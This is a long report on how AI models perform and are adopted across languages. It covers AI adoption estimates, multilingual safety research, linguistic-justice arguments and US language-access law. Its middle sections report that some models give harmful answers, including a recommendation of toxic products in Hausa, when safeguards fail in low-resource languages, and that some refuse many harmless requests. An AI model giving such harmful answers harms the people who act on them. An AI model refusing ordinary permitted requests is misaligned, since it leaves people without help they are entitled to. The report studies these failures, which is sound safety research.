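The best-known estimate comes from a Microsoft paper, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir et al., 2025), which compared AI use in 147 economies. The researchers classed each country as high-, mid- or low-resource based on its dominant language, which GPT-5 identified from the CIA World Factbook. In 2025, an average of 9.9% of working-age people used AI in the low-resource countries, compared with 21.3% in the others.

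Low-resource countries also tend to be poorer, so the researchers adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and age structure. Their main method gives the most weight to other countries that resemble the low-resource ones in these respects. It estimates that 12.1% of people in the low-resource countries would use AI if their language had more text, instead of 10.0%, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The adjustments therefore account for more than four fifths of the original difference.

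The researchers describe the remaining gap as about 20% because they divide the 2.1-point difference by the observed 10.0%. Dividing it by the 12.1% they would expect without the language disadvantage gives a shortfall of 17%.

They also tried three other methods. In the table, a negative number would mean that low-resource countries use AI more than comparable countries.

| Method | Estimated gap, in points | 95% interval |
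|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |
| Weighting only | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting with a further regression adjustment | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Weighted regression designed for percentages (main result) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |

Two of the four intervals barely include zero. All four estimates are in the same direction, but they come from the same data, so they are not independent confirmations.

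The intervals are wide partly because the comparison group is small in practice. When countries have unequal weights, the effective size of a group is

n = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of country i. With equal weights, n would simply be the number of countries, which is more than 100 here. It was 21, probably because few countries with a well-resourced language are as poor and badly connected as the low-resource ones.

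Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between 2024 and 2025. They estimated a change of 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. That interval is very wide compared with the gap itself, which is about two points, so the result doesn't show that the gap stayed the same.

### Doubtful labels and shared averages

Some of the country labels are hard to defend. Kenya and Nigeria count as high-resource, presumably because English is an official language there, although hundreds of other languages are in daily use. Malawi, where English is also official, counts as low-resource. Indonesia also counts as low-resource, although the study lists Indonesian as mid-resource. Paraguay counts as high-resource, although most Paraguayans speak Guarani, one of the study's three examples of a low-resource language.

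Errors like these usually make a real difference look smaller, because they mix the two groups. The researchers say they found similar or larger effects when they classified countries in other ways. But the errors matter most where the weights are largest. The poorest countries in the comparison group include Chad, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the study labels high-resource. French has long been the language of government there, but many people mainly speak something else. So the study may largely be comparing countries whose people have much the same language problem.

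The usage figures are also less reliable than they look. Misra, Wang and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that Microsoft starts with the share of Windows users who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It multiplies this by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, then scales the result up for phones, assuming that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their general web use.

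For 36 of the 147 economies, Microsoft had too little data and used a regional average. These include 18 of the 38 countries labelled low-resource. Twelve West African countries share the figure of 8.71%, including Nigeria, labelled high-resource, and Ghana, labelled low-resource. A shared average hides any difference within the region. It also makes the margins of error too small, because one number repeated twelve times is treated as twelve separate measurements.

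Malawi's figure, 8.91%, is the same as Angola's, Madagascar's and Mozambique's. Dividing it by the share of Malawians who are online implies that 46% of Malawi's internet users use AI, and the same calculation gives 66% for Uganda. These numbers are not believable as national estimates.

### Is language the cause?

Even with perfect labels and usage figures, comparing countries could not show that language was the cause. The study doesn't adjust for schooling or literacy, which affect how many people can use a chatbot in any language. It also has no data on which language people used with AI, so a Malawian accountant who writes to ChatGPT in English counts as a user in a low-resource country, and a Yoruba speaker in Nigeria who gives up after a poor answer counts as a non-user in a high-resource one.

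Misra and colleagues, who developed the metric, point to a different barrier. They concluded that internet access, rather than a lack of demand, was the main obstacle. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own data, only 9% of working-age people used AI. Among those who were online, the share was 23%, compared with 20% in the other economies. In Zambia, the share was 12% overall and 34% among people online. In Pakistan, it was 10% overall and 33% among people online.

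Zambia and Pakistan both count as low-resource-language countries, so weak AI support for local languages has not stopped many people already online there from using AI. But English has official status in both countries, and people with a computer are more likely to know it. Those who are still offline may be the people who need an assistant in Bemba or Saraiki. If so, the language barrier will become more visible as internet access improves.

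Data from Windows computers would also miss much AI use, such as a farmer talking to a chatbot in a messaging app on a cheap phone. Language could therefore affect such users more than the 2.1-point estimate suggests, or they may be finding ways around the problem that Microsoft cannot observe.

Independent sources don't settle the question. The metric's developers compared their figures with Google searches for "ChatGPT" and took the high interest in Sri Lanka, Nepal and Pakistan as support. But by their own measure, only 12% of Sri Lankans who are online use AI, well below average. Many Sri Lankans may search for ChatGPT without becoming regular users, or use it mainly on phones. A World Bank study ranked Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis highest for ChatGPT traffic per internet user, but the metric's developers suspect this reflects a few heavy users in very small populations.

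### Usage in 2026

Microsoft has since published regular updates that compare the Global North, broadly the richer countries, with the Global South, but they include no new estimate of the effect of language. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

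| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft presents the gap in percentage points, and by that measure it has widened steadily, but AI use has grown at nearly the same rate in the Global North and the Global South. The Global South also includes Spanish-, Arabic- and Chinese-speaking countries, so the comparison is mostly by income.

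Microsoft cites South Korea and Japan as evidence that better language support brings more users. AI use in South Korea rose from 25.9% to 30.7% between the first and second halves of 2025. On a Korean university entrance test, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft calls this an encouraging sign for languages with less training data, but acknowledges that Korean is not one of them.

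But at about the same time, the South Korean government promoted AI in schools and public services, and in April 2025 a craze for ChatGPT images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli brought in millions of first-time users. The United Arab Emirates gained almost as many points in the same half-year, and Microsoft attributes the country's lead to years of government policy rather than to improvements in models' Arabic. In Japan, use grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 as models improved on Japanese exams, but this is also a correlation, and Japanese has plenty of text to train on.

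Microsoft also lists the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest in relative terms over that period. Five of them (Mongolia, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Cambodia) are labelled low-resource in the adoption study. Their growth ranged from 25% in Cambodia to 32% in Mongolia, compared with 18% worldwide. Most of these countries started from very low levels, so the 31% increase in Laos amounts to less than two percentage points. Still, the growth shows that a low-resource national language does not prevent rapid adoption. It is also consistent with better models bringing in new users, but Microsoft does not separate that effect from the effects of cheaper phones, free services or use in Russian and English.

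### From a wrong answer to a real loss

Usage figures show whether people open a chatbot and test scores show how often it is right, but neither shows whether a farmer lost a crop or a patient took the wrong dose. A study that measured these effects directly would follow people who ask the same assistant in different languages and compare what happened next. It could check farmers' planting dates and harvests, whether patients went to a clinic in time, what pupils learned, and whether applicants got the benefits they were entitled to.

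Such a study would also need to record what help people had before. If a chatbot gives correct advice 70% of the time in Chichewa and 95% in English, Chichewa speakers get worse service, but they may still be better off than with no adviser, provided they can tell when to doubt the answer. Fluent but wrong advice could leave them worse off than no advice would, especially if it replaces advice from a neighbour who knows the local soil.

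In a 2025 investigation by Isa Inuwa-Dutse, a small open OpenAI model tested in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes the investigation but reports no case of someone following the advice. The examples come from one model, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show a danger that a translated English test could easily miss, because such a test would be unlikely to include local products.

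People can try to avoid the problem by writing in English, but if their English is weak, they may get worse answers because of how the model responds to hesitant or unusual English. Better training data in Chichewa would not necessarily fix this, and speakers of high-resource languages such as Spanish could face it too. A Malawian who knows a little English has to choose between writing in Chichewa and writing in limited English, and a comparison of perfect English with perfect Chichewa doesn't measure either option as that person would experience it.

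### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Safeguards have been weaker in some languages than in English, which can affect people who are not trying to misuse a model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user had no bad intent. Other 2024 research found that models wrote more toxic text in languages with fewer resources. These studies tested models that are now old.

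One possible cause is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mostly in English, and this training carries over only partly to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful requests usually produced less than 10% of the signal they produced in English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite another study that found a shared internal pattern of refusal across languages, but that study looked at languages in which models had already learned to refuse. The two results are compatible if the pattern exists but a request in Twi fails to activate it. However, the internal signal is only indirect evidence of the answer a user receives, which is what matters to them.

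*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) is the most recent broad test of models' answers. The ETH Zurich team gave open models harmful requests in 60 languages, each paired with a harmless request in similar words. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe despite being useless. An AI model judged the answers. The table shows averages, and lower is better in every column.

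| Model | Harmful requests answered, original English | Harmful requests answered, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The direction of the gap depends on the model. Olmo, an open American model, answered none of the harmful requests in English but about one in seven in translation, while Llama answered a larger share in English. Some of the differences are too small to interpret, because the English figures come from only 200 requests, so a single request accounts for 0.5%. But a developer who tested Olmo only in English would have missed the problem.

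Qwen did well on both measures. GPT-OSS, the model in the Hausa investigation, rarely answered harmful requests but refused almost a third of the harmless ones. A needless refusal also fails a farmer who wants to know how to poison rats in a grain store. A model that reliably refuses obviously harmful requests can still recommend a toxic product by mistake when answering a harmless question, which it has no reason to refuse.

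The refusal figures are probably too high. When safety experts who spoke the languages checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals were reasonable. The averages also combine high- and low-resource languages, so they don't show whether speakers of low-resource languages get more needless refusals than others.

### Safety training in more languages

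Neuwinger and colleagues then tested whether safety training in 44 languages would help. They first tuned small models on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general instructions, then used preference tuning on the models' own answers. The table shows the results before and after both steps on the same 60-language test and on school mathematics problems in English.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics |
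|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

After training, all four models answered fewer harmful requests, and the improvement was nearly as large in languages the training did not include. Both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests, but Olmo refused seven times as many of them as before. Every model's mathematics score fell by 7 to 16 points, and the researchers suspect this is partly due to the quality of the general instructions in the mixture. A larger developer might avoid much of that loss by adding this data to its normal training.

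Translated examples can also cause problems in safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, which adapted safety examples to local cultures in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, and had native speakers check them. A safety filter trained on these examples did better outside English than filters trained on translated English data. In Singapore, developers of another filter found that adding examples that had only been translated made it worse. The quality of examples can also matter more than their number. In Hindi, 40,000 carefully selected examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unselected ones.

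Such data can help the smallest languages only to a limited extent. One study in the review found that safety training mainly helped languages that were already well represented in pretraining. Another found that tuning a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the new text is harmless. Teams that adapt a model to one language therefore need to test its safety again, both in that language and in English. Zamir and colleagues tested the safety of their Chichewa model only in English.

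Many services also use a separate filter to check requests and answers. Developers of recent filters claim to cover as many as 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that the filters' multilingual training data relies heavily on machine-translated English examples. For languages that few models support, translating the text into English before checking it often works better. Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer safety tests for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. Their review covers only studies published in English, so it may have missed local work. Still, developers have far fewer tests for checking a model in Hausa or Yoruba than in English.

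## Is worse performance in a language a form of unequal access?

Worse performance in a language is unequal access if access means being able to benefit from a service, not just being allowed to use it. It is harder to show that anyone has a duty to correct the inequality, or how much that duty would require.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. AI services are becoming a route to important goods, such as education, health advice and public services.
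2. People have access to a service only to the extent that they can get use from it.
3. How much use they get from an AI service depends on how well it performs in their language.
4. People did not choose the disadvantage of speaking a language in which AI performs badly.
5. Therefore, unequal performance between languages is unequal access to important goods, and the people who lose by it are not to blame.
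6. Therefore, someone has a duty to reduce it.

Christian Dawson and David Castillo Parra defend the first step in CircleID's *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?* (2026), where they write that AI is rapidly becoming the main way billions of people use the internet. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, the web page of a fund for African language data, links missing languages to barriers in education, healthcare information and public services. Dawson runs an internet industry group and Microsoft sells AI, so both have reasons to stress its importance. Most people in countries with low-resource languages don't use AI, and a Malawian farmer probably gets advice from neighbours, the radio or a government adviser. The first step would be much stronger if the government replaced its advisers with a chatbot.

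The second premise draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that what matters is people's capabilities, what they are able to do and be, rather than the goods they have. An online form is no use to a person who can't read it. Ramothwa (2025), in *Linguistic Exclusion in South African E-Governance*, found that language barriers limit how far speakers of Xitsonga, a language of South Africa, can use the government's digital services.

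The third premise has a counterpart in research on fair AI. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide from an open-source software project, distinguishes two kinds of harm. An allocation harm can occur when an AI system withholds opportunities, resources or information, for example by rejecting a loan application. A quality-of-service harm can occur when a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it withholds nothing from either. Microsoft's *Fairness-related harms in AI systems* gives speech recognition as an example of a quality-of-service harm.

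By these definitions, a chatbot that is weak in Chichewa causes a quality-of-service harm. Under the access argument, the two harms can have the same effect. If the chatbot is the farmer's only source of planting advice, a useless answer leaves the farmer as badly informed as no answer would.

Worse performance in a language can count as unequal access because access comes in degrees. Yoruba speakers have nearly equal access to a model that scores 1.5% lower in Yoruba than in English, at least for the kind of question tested, but Inuktitut speakers have hardly any access to a model that writes nonsense in Inuktitut. A critic could say that this stretches the word "access", since a slow phone also makes a chatbot less useful, and few people would say that its owner lacks access to the chatbot. The best reply is that a person can have less access without lacking it entirely.

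The fourth premise matters because many theories of justice accept inequalities that result from people's own choices. In a lecture at the Collège de France, the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs included individual responsibility among the principles that can justify an inequality. But children don't choose their first language, and a single speaker can do little to increase the amount of text that exists in it.

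In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) distinguish between advantages a language has through luck and those that come from people's work. Dutch benefits from a model trained on English because the two languages happen to be similar. Labelled data, however, takes work to produce. On one view of fairness, a performance gap between languages is acceptable if it reflects how much work people have put into each one. This view is more convincing for languages than for individual speakers, because a Chichewa-speaking farmer gets worse answers whether or not other people could have collected more data.

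The first conclusion is fairly secure because it depends mainly on what access means and how language affects use. The second needs a further premise, that people or institutions should reduce unchosen inequalities in important goods when they can do so without an unreasonable burden. It also requires that someone have this duty.

### Linguistic justice

Political philosophers have discussed similar duties in connection with schools, public services and the spread of English. This work belongs to the field of linguistic justice, which covers how states, institutions and people should respond to differences in language. Philosophers in the field have only begun to consider AI. The organisers of the ECPR conference panel *Linguistic Justice and Technology* described the questions new technology raises for the field as "largely unexplored".

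Van Parijs (2011), in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World*, welcomes the spread of English as a common language but argues that it can be unjust in three ways. Native speakers benefit from the effort others put into learning English without sharing in it. They also have better opportunities, because their language has become more valuable. And giving one language privileges shows less respect for the others.

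Each of these has a parallel in AI. English speakers get the best service from AI models without having to learn another language, which can give them an advantage in studying or finding work. A Chichewa speaker who gets a reply in English may take it as a sign that Chichewa counts for less.

Alan Patten proposes that states support several languages in proportion to how many people speak them, instead of only the majority language. As Shorten and Morales-Gálvez (2026) explain in *Equality Amongst Speakers of English*, this allows for only modest services in less widely spoken languages. The principle suits schools, which cost more when they have more pupils. But much of the cost of adding a language to a model is the same however many people speak it, because the developer needs similar amounts of text and similar tests. If funding exactly matched speaker numbers, a language with a million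 speakers would get a thousandth as much as one with a billion, which might be too little to build anything useful.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes poor digital support wrong. Shorten's *What's Wrong with Linguistic Digital Exclusion?* compares three explanations: poor support puts languages at risk of extinction, threatens important interests of their speakers, and undermines speakers' capability to flourish. He proposes combining them. The access argument relies only on speakers' interests and capability to flourish, so it gives no reason to support a language whose speakers all get what they need in another one. The risk of extinction could be such a reason, and so could the role of language in people's identity. May's *Linguistic Justice and the Politics of English(es)* accuses earlier political theory of neglecting that role.

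### Adding up access across languages

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a way to measure how well a technology serves all the world's languages together. They first define the utility of the technology in each language:

u = performance in the language / best possible performance

A perfect system has a utility of 1. When the best possible performance is unknown or out of reach, they use the best result in any language instead. They then take a weighted average over all languages:

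M = Σ nᵗu / Σ nᵗ

Here n is the number of speakers of a language, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that the person doing the calculation chooses. Every speaker has the same weight when t = 1, and every language has the same weight when t = 0.

Suppose there are only three languages, with 1,000 million, 100 million and 1 million speakers, and a chatbot's utility in them is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. At t = 1, the total is (1,000 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 1,101, or 0.98. The table shows how the weights and the total change with t.

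| t | Weight of the large language | Weight of the medium language | Weight of the small language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 74.2% | 23.5% | 2.3% | 0.93 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.67 |

At t = 1, the chatbot looks almost perfect, even though a million people get very little from it. The problem shows up in the total at t = 0, but only because each speaker of the small language then counts a thousand times as much as each speaker of the large one.

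The choice of t also affects which language a developer should improve first. At t = 1, making the chatbot perfect in the medium language would raise the total 25 times as much as making it perfect in the small language, but at t = 0 it would raise the total only a quarter as much. The priority switches at about t = 0.3.

Blasi and colleagues found the same pattern in the technology of 2021. When they gave all speakers equal weight, the priorities were languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already had fairly good technology. When they balanced speakers against languages, the priorities were large but neglected languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. When they emphasised languages, the priorities were those of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. The systems they measured are now old, but priorities still depend on whether one counts people or languages.

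They caution that test performance may not be proportional to real usefulness, and that people may benefit differently from the same performance. A farmer might get no benefit from a chatbot until it is right often enough to trust. They also assume that all speakers of a language understand and accept its standard form, although they found utility in question answering about 10% lower for Swahili speakers on the Tanzanian coast than for those in Kenya.

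### Equality, a minimum or priority

One objection to demanding equal performance across languages is that a weaker service still helps. If a chatbot helps English speakers a lot and Chichewa speakers a little, both groups are better off than they were without it. A company could achieve equality by making the English version worse, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

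The same objection can apply to Blasi and colleagues' measure. When utility is relative to the best result in any language, and that result is in English, a decline in English performance would raise the utility of every other language, and therefore the total, even though nobody got better service.

The objection defeats strict equality as the only goal, but the access argument can use a different standard. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez, who favour equality, distinguish it from sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough, and priority, the view that improving the lives of the worst off should come first.

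Some researchers call for strict equality. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) proposes that multilingual models come with "explicit guarantees of performance parity or fairness across languages". In Fairlearn's terms, this is a parity constraint, which requires some aspect of a system's behaviour to be comparable across groups. A model with a 2% error rate in English and 9% in Chichewa would not meet this constraint.

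Sufficiency also has a formal version, which Fairlearn calls bounded group loss:

average error in group a ≤ ζ, for every group a

If the limit ζ is 10%, the same model passes. But someone has to set the limit, and an error rate that is reasonable for recipes could be far too high for medicine doses. The standard also allows any inequality among groups that all meet it.

Choudhury and Deshpande recommend giving priority to the language a model handles worst when choosing between models. If one model does at least as well as the others in every language, a developer should use it. Otherwise, they suggest choosing the model that scores highest in its worst language. They base this rule on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that social arrangements should favour the worst off.

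The rule can reverse a choice based on averages. On a test of labelling parts of speech, XLM-R averaged 72.6 across languages and scored 15.9 in its worst one. MMTE, another multilingual model of the time, averaged 72.3 but scored 43.1 in its worst. A developer would choose XLM-R for its 0.3-point lead if they compared averages, but MMTE if they compared each model's score in its worst language.

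Choudhury and Deshpande also give a practical reason for the rule, which applies when a developer doesn't know how much people will use each language. A model's average score across users is lowest if everyone uses its worst language, so the model that scores highest in its worst language has the highest guaranteed average.

To see how the standards differ, suppose that a developer can choose one of three plans for the chatbot in the earlier example, and that a utility of 0.5 is enough for ordinary needs.

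| Plan | Large language | Medium language | Small language | Total at t = 1 | Total at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Improve the medium language | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Improve the small language | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Make all three equal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Strict equality favours the last plan, although that plan makes the chatbot worse for almost everyone. Sufficiency favours improving the small language, because only that plan brings all three up to 0.5. Choudhury and Deshpande's rule favours the same plan. Maximising the benefit per speaker favours the medium language.

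The case for priority is less clear when it applies to people instead of languages. Improving the medium language gives 100 million people a gain of 0.1 each, while improving the small one gives a million people 0.3 each. The second plan is better only if the same gain counts more than 33 times as much for a speaker of the small language. Giving the worst off some extra weight is easy to defend, but a factor of 33 is much harder. Choudhury and Deshpande avoid this problem by treating each language as a unit, though they acknowledge that a system's true usefulness depends on the people who use it.

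A minimum quality for everyone, with priority for those below it, seems the most defensible standard for health advice or planting dates. A farmer needs to know the right month to plant, and a better answer for someone in London does not make that information less useful. Equality matters more when people compete. If pupils use AI tutors to study for the same university entrance exam, a better tutor in English puts pupils who study in other languages at a disadvantage, even if every tutor is good enough to help.

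### Speakers who also know English

Many speakers of low-resource languages can use a chatbot in another language. A Zulu speaker who is fluent in English can get the same service as someone in London, so a weak Zulu version may do her little harm. Comparisons between languages don't account for this. If half of the million people in the example also spoke the large language fluently, the average utility available to the whole group would be 0.6 rather than 0.2.

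This leaves fewer people with a complaint, but still many. Few Malawians speak English, and those with the least schooling have had the least chance to learn it. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez cite a common estimate that learning an additional language takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Even after learning it, people may express themselves less precisely and risk being misunderstood, which matters when they describe a symptom to a chatbot.

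Theorists also disagree about who should pay for people to learn a common language. In *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride*, Van Parijs proposes that each group's share of the cost be proportional to its benefit. Others deny that native English speakers are taking advantage of anyone, or that doing so would be wrong. The access argument doesn't depend on who is right, because a farmer who cannot use a service lacks access to it whether or not English speakers have gained unfairly.

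### What companies owe

A company that publishes an English newspaper has no general duty to print a Chichewa edition. Defenders of AI companies can say the same about chatbots, particularly when a language would bring in less money than it costs to support.

Under this argument, someone has a duty, but not necessarily a company. OpenGlobalRights' *A language of no importance* calls for private companies, public bodies and civil society to work together on the problem. The duty is clearest for a government that delivers services through AI, because it already owes those services to all its citizens. If it buys a chatbot that half of its citizens can't use, it has failed them even if the company has met the terms of its contract.

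Markets alone probably won't solve the problem. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. That result is about research, not products, but companies have at least as much reason as researchers to focus on languages where there is more money.

Some companies have already accepted part of the responsibility. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* is a joint commitment that lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation. It says AI needs to work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them", which is a standard of sufficiency. A voluntary goal like this gives others grounds to criticise the companies, but it gives no individual speaker a right to better service.

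A company could have a smaller duty to be accurate about which languages its models can handle. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "representation washing" for coverage figures that include languages a system serves poorly. Accurate information costs much less to provide than good performance, and it lets speakers decide when to look for help elsewhere.

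### Poverty and connectivity

Income, electricity and internet access appear to explain most of the difference in AI use between countries with low-resource languages and other countries. A critic could conclude that money for language data would do more good if it were spent on phones and power lines.

But people need all of these at once. If 30% of a population is online and 40% of those people can use a chatbot in a language they know, only 12% of the population can use one. Doubling either figure would double that share, so the better investment depends on what each improvement costs.

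Poverty and language barriers can also make each other worse. TRT Balkan's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* points out that the users who can least afford it often pay more to process the same text and get less reliable results. The partners in the Gates Foundation's commitment acknowledge that connectivity, electricity and cheap devices need attention too. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* describes projects that address language along with cost, devices and literacy.

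The objection does show that unequal access by language isn't automatically the most urgent inequality. In a village without electricity, a better Chichewa model would help nobody until the power arrived. The money for the model might do more good there if it were spent on electricity first, or on a service that needs no computer.

### A gap that may close by itself

The strongest models now score almost as well in Yoruba as in English on some standard tests, and nobody had to impose a duty on their developers. If general progress continues to close the gap, special efforts may be unnecessary.

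Occhini and colleagues found the opposite trend in the number of models that developers build for each language. They counted the models and datasets listed for each language on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, using archived pages from December of each year from 2020 to 2025. When they ranked languages by number of models, the number fell with rank r roughly as

number of models ∝ r^(−α)

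For languages ranked above 116th, α was 0.89, so a language at twice the rank of another had about 54% as many models. Below that point, α was 1.69, and a language at twice the rank had 31% as many. The languages ranked above 116th are mostly official languages of states or international bodies. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom gained about four.

The number of speakers explained only part of this. On average, a language with ten times as many speakers had about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers. Nigerian Pidgin had ten models for some 85 million speakers.

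*Structural Silence* (2026), a paper on Bengali, describes a self-reinforcing cycle that could produce this pattern. Languages with more text get better models, and better models attract more users and investment, which lead to further development.

These findings don't contradict the test results. As Occhini and colleagues acknowledge, a listing on Hugging Face is evidence of effort but doesn't show that the model works. A single commercial model can also improve in a hundred languages without adding a hundred models to the site, and English could gain thousands of redundant models while the gap users experience narrows.

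Still, the count is a reason to doubt that progress will reach every language by itself. Even a large model needs some text in a language to work well in it, so the objection is weaker for languages with hardly any text than for languages like Yoruba. Where the gap is closing, people who need the service now may still have a claim to help before it closes.

### Communities that do not want the technology

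Some communities may not want AI in their language. Text and recordings that improve a chatbot can also help a hostile government monitor what people say. Elders may consider some stories unsuitable for outsiders, or worry that a company will profit from them. Poor support can also do harm. *No Language Left Behind?* questions whether digital inclusion always benefits a language, citing the unpredictable behaviour of Google's search suggestions in Amharic, Kiswahili and Somali.

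In Sen's view, what matters is that people are able to use a service, even if they choose not to. A duty to offer good service in a language therefore doesn't imply a right to collect its speakers' text without permission. The Gates Foundation's partners call for consent and data sovereignty, meaning a community's control over its own data. Speakers also need a role in the work. In TRT Balkan's article, the researcher Nigatu stresses that the extent of their involvement in what others do for their language matters.

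Consent is harder to settle when members of a community disagree. A council may refuse to share recordings while a mother wants health advice in the same language. The council's refusal may be decisive if the language belongs to the community as a whole. But if access is owed to each person, her claim still counts, and a developer could try to help her without the disputed recordings, for example by using text that other speakers have freely agreed to provide.

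## What have governments, companies and funders done about it?

None of the main AI or language laws in the United States, the European Union, South Africa or India requires an AI service to work equally well in every language. Some of them require hospitals and public offices to serve people in a language they understand, which limits how those bodies can use AI. Companies and funders have promised more than the law requires, including a goal of reaching 3.4 billion people by 2031, but nobody can enforce their promises.

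### Language access in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars programs that receive federal money, such as state benefits offices, from discriminating by race, color or national origin. It does not list language, but in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), a case about Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco, the Supreme Court ruled that failing to help people who know little English could violate the law. Federal agencies also had rules against practices that unintentionally put one group at a disadvantage, known as disparate impact.

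Disparate impact, meaning discriminatory effect regardless of intent, matters more than intent for AI. A benefits office whose chatbot misunderstands Hmong has probably bought a poor product without meaning to harm Hmong speakers. Individuals have been unable to sue under the disparate-impact rules since 2001, when the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a case about Alabama's English-only driving test. The decision left enforcement to the agencies, and some of them have now repealed the rules.

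In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language by executive order and withdrew a 2000 order telling agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In a memo on carrying this out, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), the Attorney General asked agencies to consider offering services only in English where the law allows, and using AI translation to save money. She also directed them to stop relying on disparate impact. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations that December (Federal Register, 2025). The Transportation Department's matching rule (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on June 11.

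Lawyers disagree about how much of the old duty remains. The Attorney General treats *Lau* as overruled. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025) disputes this, because *Sandoval* limited who can sue but left Title VI's protections unchanged. The order and memo apply only to federal agencies, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out, so they did not change the duties of a local health department that takes federal money. The later repeals, however, narrowed the regulations for organisations funded by the two departments.

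The Washington Times (2026) reported that some federal resources in languages other than English had disappeared, although the executive order did not require agencies to remove them. House Democrats responded in January 2026 with a bill, released by the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus (2026), that would require every agency to have a language access plan.

### When a person has to check the machine

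Health care has the most specific rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health money. Its regulations, set out in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, require them to take reasonable steps to give each person with limited English meaningful access. Language help must be free, accurate and timely. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

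- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original is complex, technical or non-literal.

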